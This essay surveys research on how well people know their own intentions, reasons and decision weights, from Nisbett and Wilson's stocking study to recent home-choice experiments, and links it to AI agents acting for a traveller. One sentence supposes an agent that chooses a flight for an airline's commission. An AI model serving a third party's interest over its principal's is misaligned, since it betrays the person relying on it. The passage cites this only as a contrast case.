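# Limits of People's Knowledge of Their Own Intentions and Reasons

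## What people report when they state an intention or a reason

In psychology and philosophy, self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of their own mind, including what they believe, want, feel and intend, and why they acted as they did. Philosophers from Descartes onwards have tended to treat at least part of it as unusually secure, while experimental psychologists have mostly documented its failures. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices, and that they base their explanations on general ideas about what would plausibly cause what. The article is among the most cited on consciousness, yet Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, wrote that no empirical research programme was continuing the work. In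 some later experiments, people explain choices they never made, while in others, such as those of Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, they describe their own choices with surprising accuracy. The dispute now has practical importance because people use words to tell AI systems what to do for them.

### Four reports about one booking

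Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent, a program that can search, fill in forms and pay, to book "a cheap flight" to Lisbon. The traveller is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The agent finds two flights and asks which to book. At the top of the screen is a direct flight at noon for €95, and below it is a 6 a.m. flight with a change for €60. The traveller chooses the noon flight. A week later a friend asks how it went, and the traveller says the booking was good because it was cheap for a direct flight.

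At least four different reports could come out of this episode.

| Report | What the traveller might say | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What I intend | "I want a cheap flight." | Nothing that commands general agreement |
| What I chose | "I took the noon flight." | The booking record |
| Which criteria I applied | "I went mostly by price, then by the hour." | The pattern across many choices |
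| What caused my choice | "I took it because it was cheap for a direct flight." | An experiment in which someone changes one circumstance |

People's reports of what they chose seem the most reliable, but even these can be wrong. Many people fail to notice when an experimenter hands them the option they rejected, a failure known as choice blindness, and go on to give reasons for choosing it.

Criteria and causes are easy to confuse because people use "because" for both. Criteria are the features of the flights that the traveller weighed, and psychologists use "attribute weight" for how much a feature counts in someone's choices. A cause is anything that made a difference to the outcome, whether or not it is a feature of a flight. For example, the noon flight was at the top of the screen, and the traveller may have been tired. Someone can report their criteria correctly and still not realise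 that the order of the list settled a close decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) distinguishes knowing one's attitudes, including beliefs, desires and intentions, from knowing what caused them. For attitudes, it finds no workable measure that philosophers generally regard as overriding a person's own word. If the traveller says "I wanted something cheap", there is no equivalent of the booking record to check this against. Nisbett and Wilson were sceptical about people's knowledge of causes, but they counted plans and evaluations among the things that a person knows better than an observer does. This was a concession based on what almost all psychologists and philosophers would say, not on an experiment.

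### Sincere and false

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true, and neither property guarantees the other. If a traveller clicks on the first flight without reading further and then tells a friend that they carefully compared fares, they are lying if they know this is false and confabulating if they believe it. Confabulating means giving a false account of one's own reasons or actions without noticing that it is made up.

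Some philosophers define confabulation differently. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define it by its poor grounding, because a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still give a true answer by accident. The choice of definition makes little difference in most experiments, since the typical confabulated claim is both poorly grounded and false. But it does affect how to interpret a correct answer. A traveller who guesses at a reason and happens to be right has given an accurate report but still does not know why they chose as they did.

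Bortolotti also describes three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say that it was the brightest. Sylvia thought it was the brightest and took it for that reason, so her belief about the stockings is false but her account of her choice is accurate. Roberto took his pair because of its position and came to believe it was the brightest while explaining his choice, so he is confabulating. Swati also took hers because of its position, but she hears "why?" as a request for a good reason and gives one, without claiming that it was why she chose the pair. The friend's question to the traveller could likewise be heard as a request for the actual reason or for a good one, and the answer alone would not reveal how the traveller understood it.

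According to Bortolotti, people who confabulate a reason still know what they chose and what their attitudes are, but not how they came by them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the error can go further. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his argument, a shopper who says "I thought this pair was softest" may be wrong both about what caused the choice and about ever having had that thought. Similarly, the traveller may not have judged the noon fare cheap until the friend asked. If Carruthers is right, errors about causes also affect reports of what people think and want, so they can't be confined to the bottom row of the table.

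Forgetting is another kind of failure. A traveller who cannot recall the airline once knew it, and seeing the ticket may bring it back. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, distinguish material that someone has pushed out of awareness from mental processing that was never open to awareness. The first was once conscious and may be recoverable; people whom experimenters had told to forget a set of words still did well when they only had to recognise them. On their view, much mental processing is of the second kind, which no motive keeps hidden and no reminder can restore. If the order of the list influenced the traveller in that way, prompting would not help him recall it.

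The two failures can occur together, since a person may fill a gap in memory with a false explanation. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with memory impairments who has been married for thirty years but says it has been four months. When asked how he can have four children after so short a marriage, he says, falsely but without intending to deceive, that they are adopted.

### Introspection and self-inference

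Even if the traveller's explanation is true, the traveller could have reached it in either of two ways. One is introspection, in which people learn about their own minds in a way that no one else can. The other is self-inference, in which people work out their own mental states from behaviour, context and general theories, as an observer would. For example, someone might conclude that they like Thai food after noticing how often they drive across town for it, and a neighbour who knew about the trips could conclude the same.

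The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three minimal conditions for calling a process introspective: it must aim at knowledge of mental states, it must yield knowledge only of one's own mind, and it must concern what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Ordinary explanations can fail the last condition. A traveller who explains a booking a week later, for example, can at best introspect a present memory of having chosen. Most experiments on reasons also fit this condition poorly, because people answer after the choice. Psychologists use the word "introspection" more loosely than philosophers do.

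An accurate report does not prove that the person introspected. Morris and colleagues give the example of a song in one's head. A person can hear the song, or can infer that it must be there after catching themselves humming, and would name the right song either way. Nisbett and Wilson had made the same point about professionals. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say with some accuracy how much weight they give to various indicators, but they learned those weights in training and could probably have recited them before seeing a single patient or stock. They remember a rule, and it would take separate evidence to show that they also observed themselves following it.

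### Three ways to score a report

Researchers have found three main ways to test what people say about their choices, and each rests on assumptions that someone could reject.

One way to test whether people know the causes of their choices is to change a cause and see whether they mention it. Suppose 100 travellers see the noon flight at the top of the screen and 60 take it, while another 100, picked at random from the same pool, see it at the bottom and 40 take it. Position made a difference, but provided the top spot put nobody off, about 40 of the 60 would have taken the noon flight wherever it was listed. Even if none of the 60 mentions position, those 40 are right to say that it did not decide their choice. The experiment establishes that position affected the group's choices, but nobody can tell from it which 20 or so travellers were affected.

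Nisbett and Wilson, who used this method, conceded much of this. The circumstance they altered may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so a participant could rightly call something else more important. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. And because the questions came seconds or minutes after a choice, the answers cannot show that people would still miss the process if they were coached to attend to it as it happened. The method also depends on participants hearing "why?" as a question about causes, which Swati does not do.

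**Fit a model to many choices and compare it with the report.** In its standard form the model gives every option a value,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x stands for how well the option does on one attribute and each w for the weight of that attribute. The person takes the option with the higher value. Give price a weight of 0.5, a civilised hour 0.3 and a direct route 0.3, and let each flight score 1 where it is the better of the two and 0 where it is the worse. The €60 flight then comes to 0.5 and the noon flight to 0.6. So the traveller can truthfully say that price mattered most and still pay €35 more than necessary.

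A single booking, however, is consistent with many other sets of weights, including some in which price hardly counts, so the method needs a long run of choices. Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between pairs of options with nine attributes each. They looked for the weights, and the shortcuts such as going by one attribute alone, that best fitted those choices, and compared the result with what the participant reported. They treat the fitted process as ground truth, the standard for checking the reports, but it is an estimate. It assumes that people kept the same weights and method throughout, and that no attribute changed the importance of another (for example, that a 6 a.m. start does not matter more when there is also a change of planes). It also does not measure causes outside the list of attributes. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order in which the two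 options appeared, which keeps position from distorting the weights but leaves its influence unmeasured.

**The test aimed at introspection itself compares a person's accuracy with that of an informed observer who answers the same question.** Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation and the response. Morris and colleagues made the comparison stricter by showing observers all the other person's choices and paying them for accuracy. A stranger who has seen the traveller's last hundred bookings may well guess that price mattered most. If the traveller is no more accurate than the stranger, there is no need to suppose that the traveller looked inward.

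The observer comparison assumes that the two parties differ only in introspective access. But the traveller also remembers earlier trips that the observer never saw, and may hold a private theory ("I'm someone who can't face early mornings") that happens to be correct. Either could give the traveller an advantage without introspection. A tie is also ambiguous, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. To judge who is more accurate, researchers need a true answer to score both against, which they get from an experiment or a fitted model. Any flaw in that experiment or model therefore affects the comparison too.

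All three methods score reports about choices already made. None of them reaches the instruction the traveller gave at the start.

### Trying to do what the principal wants

An AI system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed this definition in 2018 under the name "alignment" and later called it "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motive, not success. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for someone it believes likes apples, but who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get that person what they wanted. By the same reasoning, an agent that books a 6 a.m. flight for a traveller who dreads early mornings may be aligned but badly informed. An agent that picks the ideal flight for the sake of an airline's commission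 is not aligned, because it wasn't trying to do what the traveller wanted.

Christiano regarded "what the principal wants" as an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and left clarifying it as part of the problem. Anyone who tests an agent needs a substitute for it, and the most readily available one is what the principal says, which then serves as ground truth for the agent's conduct. But a principal who asks for "a cheap flight" is reporting an intention, and leaves out what time to fly and whether to change planes. A principal who says "It was cheap for a direct flight" is reporting a cause, and may be in Sylvia's position or in Roberto's. It is therefore unclear what someone has checked when they find that an AI's conduct agrees with what its principal sincerely says.

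## Shoppers explaining which stockings they chose

For the best-known experiment in their 1977 article, Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey. They invited 52 passers-by to inspect four pairs of nylon stockings, say which was of the best quality and explain the choice. The four pairs were identical. Had people picked at random, each pair would have drawn about 13 votes. Instead they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. (The article gives this ratio but no figure for each position.)

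No shopper mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misheard the question or the interviewer was mad.

The two psychologists found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. A similar preference for items on the right appeared in another survey, in which 378 people judged four nightgowns. The psychologists were unsure why, but suggested that shoppers may habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see.

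The nightgowns differed, so a person who praised the fabric of one may have been right about it. The stockings were identical, so anyone who said their pair had a finer knit was wrong about the stockings. They may still have been right about why they chose that pair if, like Sylvia in Bortolotti's example, they chose it because of a difference that wasn't there. Whether they did depends on how position affected their choice.

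### Causes people miss and causes they invent

The stocking study was one of a series of small studies, and Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They added that their own predictions had been no better, since most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence them.

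In one of these studies, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and later did a word-association task. Some of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these cues made the intended answer more frequent, raising it on average from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had given an answer, they almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

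About a third did say that the pairs had probably affected them once the experimenters suggested it. To test whether students were really aware of an influence, the experimenters divided the number who reported one by the number whom the cue had probably influenced. They estimated the second number from how many more students gave the intended answer with the cue than without it. If people knew when a cue had influenced them, the result should be near 100%. It ranged from 0% for some words to 244% for another, so people missed some influences entirely and claimed others far too often. The ordinary explanations are a little more credible than this suggests, because about half of those who gave the intended answer would have given it without the cue, and some of them may well have thought of Tide because of their mother.

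In a study of the opposite mistake, citing an influence that had little or no effect, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, a passage describing the baby, or both. Average ratings of emotional impact differed between versions by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Students who saw it only afterwards predicted it would have increased the impact for them too.

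This result is harder to explain away than the one with the stockings. If the passage had really moved 86% of readers, the average should have risen, unless it badly spoiled the story for the rest. Many individual readers were therefore probably wrong, not just the group as a whole. Nisbett and Wilson conceded another possible explanation, that an experimenter who shows someone a passage and asks how it affected them may seem to expect that it did.

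### Shared theories of what causes what

The students remembered the word pairs and knew what they had answered, but still got the connection between the two wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded from these errors that people can't observe the processes behind their answers well enough to report them reliably, if they can observe them at all.

Yet people answer easily when asked for their reasons. Someone who has just recalled their mother's maiden name will usually say that it just came to them if asked how they did it, but someone asked why they like a friend will give reasons. If these reasons don't come from observing the process, they must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people draw on theories about what sort of thing causes what sort of response. Some of these are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light changed. People absorb others from their culture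 or form them by noticing what tends to go together. When they have no theory, they judge whether the supposed cause resembles the effect. Sheerness, unlike a place on the table, sounds like a reason for liking stockings.

Their example is a guest who says that they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. The guest may have reached this explanation without examining the enjoyment, by asking themselves why people in general enjoy parties and then checking that their six worst enemies weren't there. On this account, the guest knows who was there and how they felt about those people, which an outsider doesn't, but does not know what produced the enjoyment.

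If the proposal is right, outsiders from the same culture, who hold much the same theories, should give the same explanations as participants, including the wrong ones. There was already some evidence for this. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants denied that the others had influenced them, however the question was put. People who had only heard the experiments described also denied that bystanders had an effect. In the word-pair study, too, outsiders' guesses about which cues would work resembled the students' own reports, and neither matched the cues' real effects.

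Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea directly. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five things: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each of the five things had affected each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, said how such things would affect them. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly.

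| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likeability | −.31 | .89 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows that good credentials count, but had almost no accuracy about the rest. The outsiders gave much the same answers throughout, and were just as accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of .98. This is the article's best evidence for shared theories, because such theories would explain people's accurate answers as well as their mistakes. But each correlation compares only five averages, which would hide a reader who knew that the spilled coffee had put them off far more than it did most readers.

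### What a difference between groups can prove

Smith and Miller replied in the same journal in 1978. They criticised the statistical tests in several of the studies. They also reanalysed the data from the Nisbett and Bellows experiment, which fits the theory best, and reached the opposite conclusion, finding clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes.

They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to identify, since an experimenter finds a cause by comparing groups and participants see only what happens to them. Peter White made the same kind of criticism in 1980.

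In 2014, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, by Newell and Shanks, reviewed decades of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. In a published commentary on the article, Robin Hogarth recalled a scenario from one of Nisbett's seminars that makes the problem easier to see. Couples on blind dates eat in a restaurant that is either brightly or dimly lit, and more of the couples in dim light decide to meet again. If asked whether the lighting influenced them, the couples would almost certainly say no. Hogarth thinks that both the psychologist and the couples could be right. The psychologist compares evenings under both kinds of lighting, but each couple had one evening on which the lighting never changed, so nothing in their experience could have shown them that it was a cause.

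The shoppers have less of an excuse than the couples, since they could see all four positions. Still, nobody saw the same pair do better on the right than it had on the left, and the identical pairs gave shoppers little reason to suspect that position mattered.

Smith and Miller also complained that the thesis could not be falsified. If a shopper's explanation is wrong, it counts as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, and if it is right, Nisbett and Wilson can say that the shopper's theory happened to fit. But their claim that people know no more than outsiders can be tested by checking whether people explain their own choices better than outsiders do. According to Newell and Shanks, several experiments in the 1980s found that people do, and Morris and colleagues have since run a stricter version of the comparison. The claim now looks too strong, but this does not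 undermine the weaker claim that people often fill in causes from general theories.

Agreement between participants and outsiders is also a poor test because, as Adair and Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), it is confounded, meaning that it can't separate the explanation under test from rival ones. They also thought that demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what answer the experimenter expects, could account for the data. Asking shoppers which pair is best implies that one of them is, and encourages them to talk about quality.

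### Whether the shoppers got a fair question

Newell and Shanks set four requirements for any test of what people are aware of. It should be immediate, reliable, sensitive and relevant.

The stocking study does best on immediacy, which requires researchers to ask for reasons during the choice or as soon afterwards as possible. The interviewer asked people for their reasons right after they announced a choice.

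The stocking study does worse on reliability. In a reliable test, the answers don't depend on things that had no bearing on the choice, such as wanting to look sensible. Shoppers who suspected that position had swayed them would have had to tell a stranger that they had judged the stockings' quality by their place on the table. The worried glances suggest that people found this idea absurd, but they don't show whether anyone privately thought it might be true.

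A sensitive test gives people the best chance of retrieving what they know. The interviewer named position, which helps more than an open "why?", but nobody offered the shoppers a choice of descriptions. People can sometimes recognise a description of how they choose that they couldn't have produced themselves. Newell and Shanks cite a study by Harries and colleagues, who went back to doctors ten months after they had made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. The researchers had worked out from those decisions how much weight each doctor gave to features such as cholesterol and age. They then showed each doctor 12 bar charts of such weights, including the doctor's own, and asked for the three closest to their own approach. The doctors' selections included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

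The dispute about relevance is the most serious, because it concerns whether shoppers should have been asked about position or about the information they actually used. Newell and Shanks, following Smith and Miller, argue that position almost certainly was not the immediate cause of the choice. Suppose that a shopper examines the pairs from left to right, as Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in a fuller report in 1978 that people did, and follows the rule "if this one is no worse than the last, prefer it". If no pair is worse than the one before it, each becomes the favourite in turn, and the shopper ends up with the right-most pair after comparing only quality. They may wrongly believe that it is better than the others, but they are correct that they went by quality. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. Nobody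 would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person.

This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. If everyone had gone from left to right and used this rule, nobody would have chosen the left-most pair, but some shoppers did. The article doesn't mention any shopper describing such a rule, although Newell and Shanks point out that no interviewer asked about one. The rule could explain why shoppers favored pairs further to the right without any of them misreporting their reasons, but there is no direct evidence that they used it.

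*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that sceptics have mistaken the target of introspection, which is the process of deciding, not what caused that process to go as it did. On this view, the stockings' position influenced the shoppers' deliberation from outside, so failing to notice its influence is no more a failure of introspection than failing to notice that a badly ventilated room has made one tired. The article adds that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it, and an interviewer who asks "why?" after the choice invites both.

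This may well show that introspection wasn't at fault, but it does less to defend the shoppers' answers. Someone who asks why a person chose something usually wants to know what led to the choice, and learning that the error came from reasoning instead of introspection doesn't tell them. If a shop manager wanted to know why one pair was selling, "people think it's better made" would be a poor basis for predicting what would happen if the pairs swapped positions.

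Erik Helzer and David Dunning, two of Newell and Shanks's critics, made a related point. They granted that people know which considerations they weighed, but argued that people miss how the context changes the weight. In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and most respondents choose a drug that will certainly save 200 of them over one that offers a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the first drug is described as one with which 400 will certainly die, most choose the gamble, although the outcomes are the same. Each group can truthfully explain its choice in terms of certainty or risk without knowing that different wording would have changed it. Helzer and Dunning found something similar when they told people, before a decision, what most of their peers thought. People later underestimated how much their answer would have changed if their peers had favoured the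 other option. A shopper could likewise correctly report comparing the stockings' quality without knowing that their order settled the comparison.

Another critic, Jonathan Evans, accused Newell and Shanks of presuming that every decision is conscious until someone proves otherwise. He argued that if the presumption were reversed, they would find their case much harder to prove than their opponents had found theirs, and that even on the balance of probabilities the evidence would favour unconscious decisions. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues called their selection of studies biased, and asked where conscious thoughts come from if nothing unconscious precedes them. In their reply, *The primacy of conscious decision making* (2014), Shanks and Newell rejected the idea that researchers should presume decisions to be unconscious. They also kept their definition of awareness as knowledge that people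 can report when questioned carefully enough.

The stocking study can't settle which side should bear the burden of proof, but it does show a problem with the relevance requirement. To decide which question is relevant, a researcher must already have some idea of what caused the choice, and the two sides disagree about that cause.

### Reports during and after a task

One way around this is to have people talk while they decide. A shopper murmuring "this one's as good as the last" would have supported the left-to-right rule without anyone asking about it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the main theory of such think-aloud reports in the 1980s. They held that people can voice the thoughts in their short-term memory without disturbing the task, as long as those thoughts are already in words and the experimenter doesn't ask for an explanation of them. They warned that talking could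 interfere when a task already puts a heavy load on memory. They distrusted reports given afterwards, because people forget some of what they thought and make up the rest.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested this with 24 students and four tasks: adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, completing visual patterns and deciding which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff. In some sessions the students worked in silence, in some they thought aloud, and in others they worked silently and reported their thoughts right after each problem.

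Thinking aloud slowed the students on all four tasks, though reliably on only two, the anagrams and the gambles. More importantly, it changed their accuracy on two tasks, raising it by 20 percentage points on the gambles and lowering it by 14 on the additions. Ericsson and Simon's theory could allow for the fall, because the additions put a heavy load on memory, but by their criteria thinking aloud should not have affected accuracy on the gambles. It seemed more likely to affect the visual patterns, which students had to put into words before they could talk about them, but it made no significant difference there. Only six students did each combination of task and method, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should always check against a group working in silence instead of trusting the theory.

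The reports given afterwards had other problems. When students could see only their answer, they reported 25% less about the additions than when thinking aloud, and 74% less about the visual patterns. When they could see the original problem again, they made an average of 13.3 statements about an addition, compared with 10.1 while thinking aloud. They can hardly have remembered more than they thought at the time, and Russo and colleagues suspected that they were partly redoing the sum and reporting that. The comparison isn't perfect, because people thinking aloud may leave things out too.

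Both kinds of report have problems as evidence of how a person chose. Talking during the choice may change it, as it did with the gambles, and a report given even moments later may contain reconstruction. The shoppers explained their choices afterward, and the interviewer had asked for reasons, which Ericsson and Simon advised against. Russo and colleagues still thought that think-aloud reports gave more insight into how people think than any other method.

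### Causes and criteria

The shoppers' answers were reports about what caused a choice. Nobody doubted which pair they had pointed to, and nobody asked what they intended to buy. The study shows almost nothing about the criteria people apply. To find out how much sheerness matters to someone, a researcher needs options that differ in sheerness, and these did not. A shopper who went by sheerness in every other purchase would have looked just like one who never noticed it. Nisbett and Bellows came closer to testing criteria, since a reader can weigh credentials and spilled coffee when judging an applicant, but Smith and Miller found evidence of access to reasons in that experiment.

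## People reporting what mattered to them in choosing homes and films

Psychologists had been testing people's knowledge of their own criteria for years before the stocking study. Most worked from long records of judgments, such as a livestock judge's ratings of how well each of a hundred pigs would breed.

Much of this work started from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in 1952. According to *Error Parsing*, later researchers adapted it into a popular method for analysing decisions and giving judges feedback. A doctor, for example, can't see an illness directly and has to judge it from cues such as temperature and blood pressure. A researcher can measure how strongly each cue is related to the illness and to the doctor's diagnosis, and so see whether the doctor relies on the right cues. Choosing a home has no correct answer, so a researcher can measure only how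 strongly each cue is related to the person's judgment.

The usual tool for this is regression, a statistical technique that finds the weights that best reproduce a judge's verdicts from the cues. The result is a weighted sum like the one for the two flights, plus a constant. In a teaching example from the University of Pennsylvania's *Guessing means*, a judge predicts marks from two letter grades, and the best formula is 1.96 times the first grade plus 6 times the second, plus 55.3. The second grade counts about three times as much as the first. If the judge says both count equally, the report doesn't match the judgments.

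Researchers often collected such reports by having judges divide 100 points among the cues. Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971) surveyed a field that already had several hundred studies, and other researchers kept citing it for the view that people are bad at reporting how they weight cues. In *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights* (1978), John and Edwards complained that Nisbett and Wilson had adopted this view when it was already out of date. But in 2007 it was still widely accepted that people have rather poor insight into their own weights and report using more cues than a regression shows.

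### Poor insight or poor measurement

*A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) showed that the number of cues a regression finds depends partly on how researchers count them. Many researchers counted a cue as used only if its weight was statistically significant, meaning that so large a weight would rarely arise by chance if the cue made no difference. A cue with a small but real influence can easily fail this test, especially if the judge has seen few cases. In one study, 26 psychiatrists decided whether to prescribe an antipsychotic drug on the basis of eight symptoms. On average, they were counted as using 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 symptoms, depending on how strict the test was. The same decisions could therefore make a psychiatrist who claimed to consider three symptoms look either slightly or badly mistaken.

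Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, gives an even clearer example, because the judge was a formula whose method was known exactly. The formula used seven cues to estimate an applicant's chance of a university place. When the researchers ran the usual regression on its estimates, only five of the seven cues were statistically significant. A person who had followed the formula exactly and truthfully listed all seven cues would have seemed to have limited self-knowledge. Rakow concluded that when reported and fitted weights disagree, the fault may lie in the statistics or in the way researchers let people describe themselves.

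Reilly and Doherty suspected the second of these. In a 1989 study, they had students judge 160 cases with 19 cues each, then try to pick out the weights fitted to their own judgments from among those of other students. Seven of the eleven students succeeded, which they called "an astonishing degree of insight". In a 1992 study, 35 of 77 did. Reilly and Doherty thought people might know their weights reasonably well without knowing how to express them.

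Their studies also had a weakness. The students saw a zero for every cue that had failed a strict significance test, and most said they had used the pattern of zeros to identify their own results. A student might have done this by remembering which cues they had ignored, without knowing how the others compared. The zeros also didn't mean the same thing for every student. Beckstead calculated that a cue could need almost five times as much weight to avoid a zero if a student's judgments followed the fitted formula loosely rather than closely.

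Recognition is also an imperfect measure of what people know. In the study by Harries and colleagues, the doctors who picked out charts of their own prescribing habits had also stated how much weight they gave each factor. According to *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, they were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than those the researchers had worked out from their prescriptions. A doctor who fails to recognise a chart may be bad at reading charts, or may have forgotten.

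John and Edwards taught people a set of weights instead of trying to discover the ones they already had. For each of 100 diamonds, students saw ratings of its cut, colour, clarity and carat, guessed its price, and then saw the true price. A computer generated the true prices by adding 200 times the cut, 50 times the colour, 100 times the clarity and 400 times the carat rating to a fixed amount, with a little random variation. Nobody told the students the formula. Afterwards, most of the nine students in the first experiment reported weights that would have produced prices close to the true ones, although three students' reported weights did so less well than weights fitted to their guesses.

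John and Edwards saw this as strong evidence that people are aware of their mental processes. It does count against Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that professionals who report their weights accurately are reciting rules from their training, since these students had no such rules. But the students had just spent a hundred rounds learning what makes a diamond expensive, and they could have reported that without observing how they themselves arrived at a price.

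### A hundred pairs of homes

Morris and colleagues fault the research of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results. Many people take shortcuts, and a model that ignores those shortcuts will give such people the wrong weights. The team allowed for three. A person can consider only one attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or note which option is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. With the third shortcut, a home of 2,000 square feet beats one of 1,600 by the same margin as it beats one of 1,000. The third can be combined with either of the first two, but those two can't be combined with each other, so there are six possible methods, including full weighing and adding.

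The experiments used online samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender. In the first two, people chose between imaginary rental homes, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Everyone in the first experiment saw the same 100 pairs, but in the second the pairs varied from person to person. The third experiment used real films, with ratings of things like plot, dialogue and cinematography. Participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, which gave them some reason to choose what they wanted. In all three experiments, people had to wait seven seconds before each choice.

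Participants then read a plain description of each shortcut and of its opposite, and indicated which was closer to what they had done. They also reported how they had weighted the attributes by rating how much they had cared about each one, ticking the ones they had cared about at all, and naming the one that had mattered most. They hadn't known they would be asked these questions.

Meanwhile, the researchers fitted all six methods to each person's choices. Nobody is perfectly consistent, so the models allow people to choose the less valuable option some of the time. If V is the value of an option, the chance of choosing A over B is

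P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where a higher β means a more consistent person. With a β of 10, someone who values A at 0.1 more than B will choose A about 73% of the time. The researchers then estimated how probable each method was, given the choices, in a way that penalises the more flexible methods because they can fit almost anything. They also tried the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew. It found the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them, and their weights almost exactly, which goes some way towards answering Rakow's worry about the statistics. It couldn't reveal what happens when a real person uses a method that isn't among the six.

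Only 40% of participants chose in the classic way, by weighing each feature and adding up the results. Researchers who assumed everyone did this would have compared the reports of the other 60% with a method they hadn't used.

### How accurate the reports were

For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones.

| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, different pairs | Films |
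|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are high, and higher than most earlier studies had found. The averages fall only slightly without the people who used only one attribute, who made up about half of the participants in the home experiments and 15% in the film experiment. The correlations would mean less if they came mainly from these people, because their test was close to pass or fail. Naming the right attribute gives a correlation of 1, and naming a wrong one gives about −0.13. Reports about the top three attributes were also fairly accurate, at least for homes, so the high correlations do not depend on people knowing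 which attributes they had ignored.

The lower figure for films might reflect weaker self-knowledge, but it could also arise because the attributes of films tend to vary together. A film with a good plot often has good dialogue, which makes it hard to determine with any model which of the two a person is following. John and Edwards had warned about this problem in the diamond research.

People knew less about which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% correctly said, for each of the three shortcuts, whether they had used it, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. People who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as those who hadn't.

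Many people could report their weights without knowing their method, partly because of how the answers were scored. The researchers combined a person's three kinds of answer about weights according to how probable each method was, just as they did with the fitted weights. Someone whose choices clearly followed size alone therefore got credit mainly for naming size as the most important attribute, even if they believed they had balanced several things. So a person could score well on weights while being wrong about whether they had considered more than one attribute. Morris and colleagues found broadly similar results when they scored the weights in other ways, so the high correlations aren't just a product of this scoring method.

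People's accuracy surprised specialists. The team described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists who hadn't heard of them and asked them to predict the results. Their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 and none went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. On average, the specialists also predicted that 36% of people would report their whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right. They therefore underestimated how well people know what mattered to them, but were not pessimistic about self-knowledge in general.

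### When accurate weights pick the wrong home

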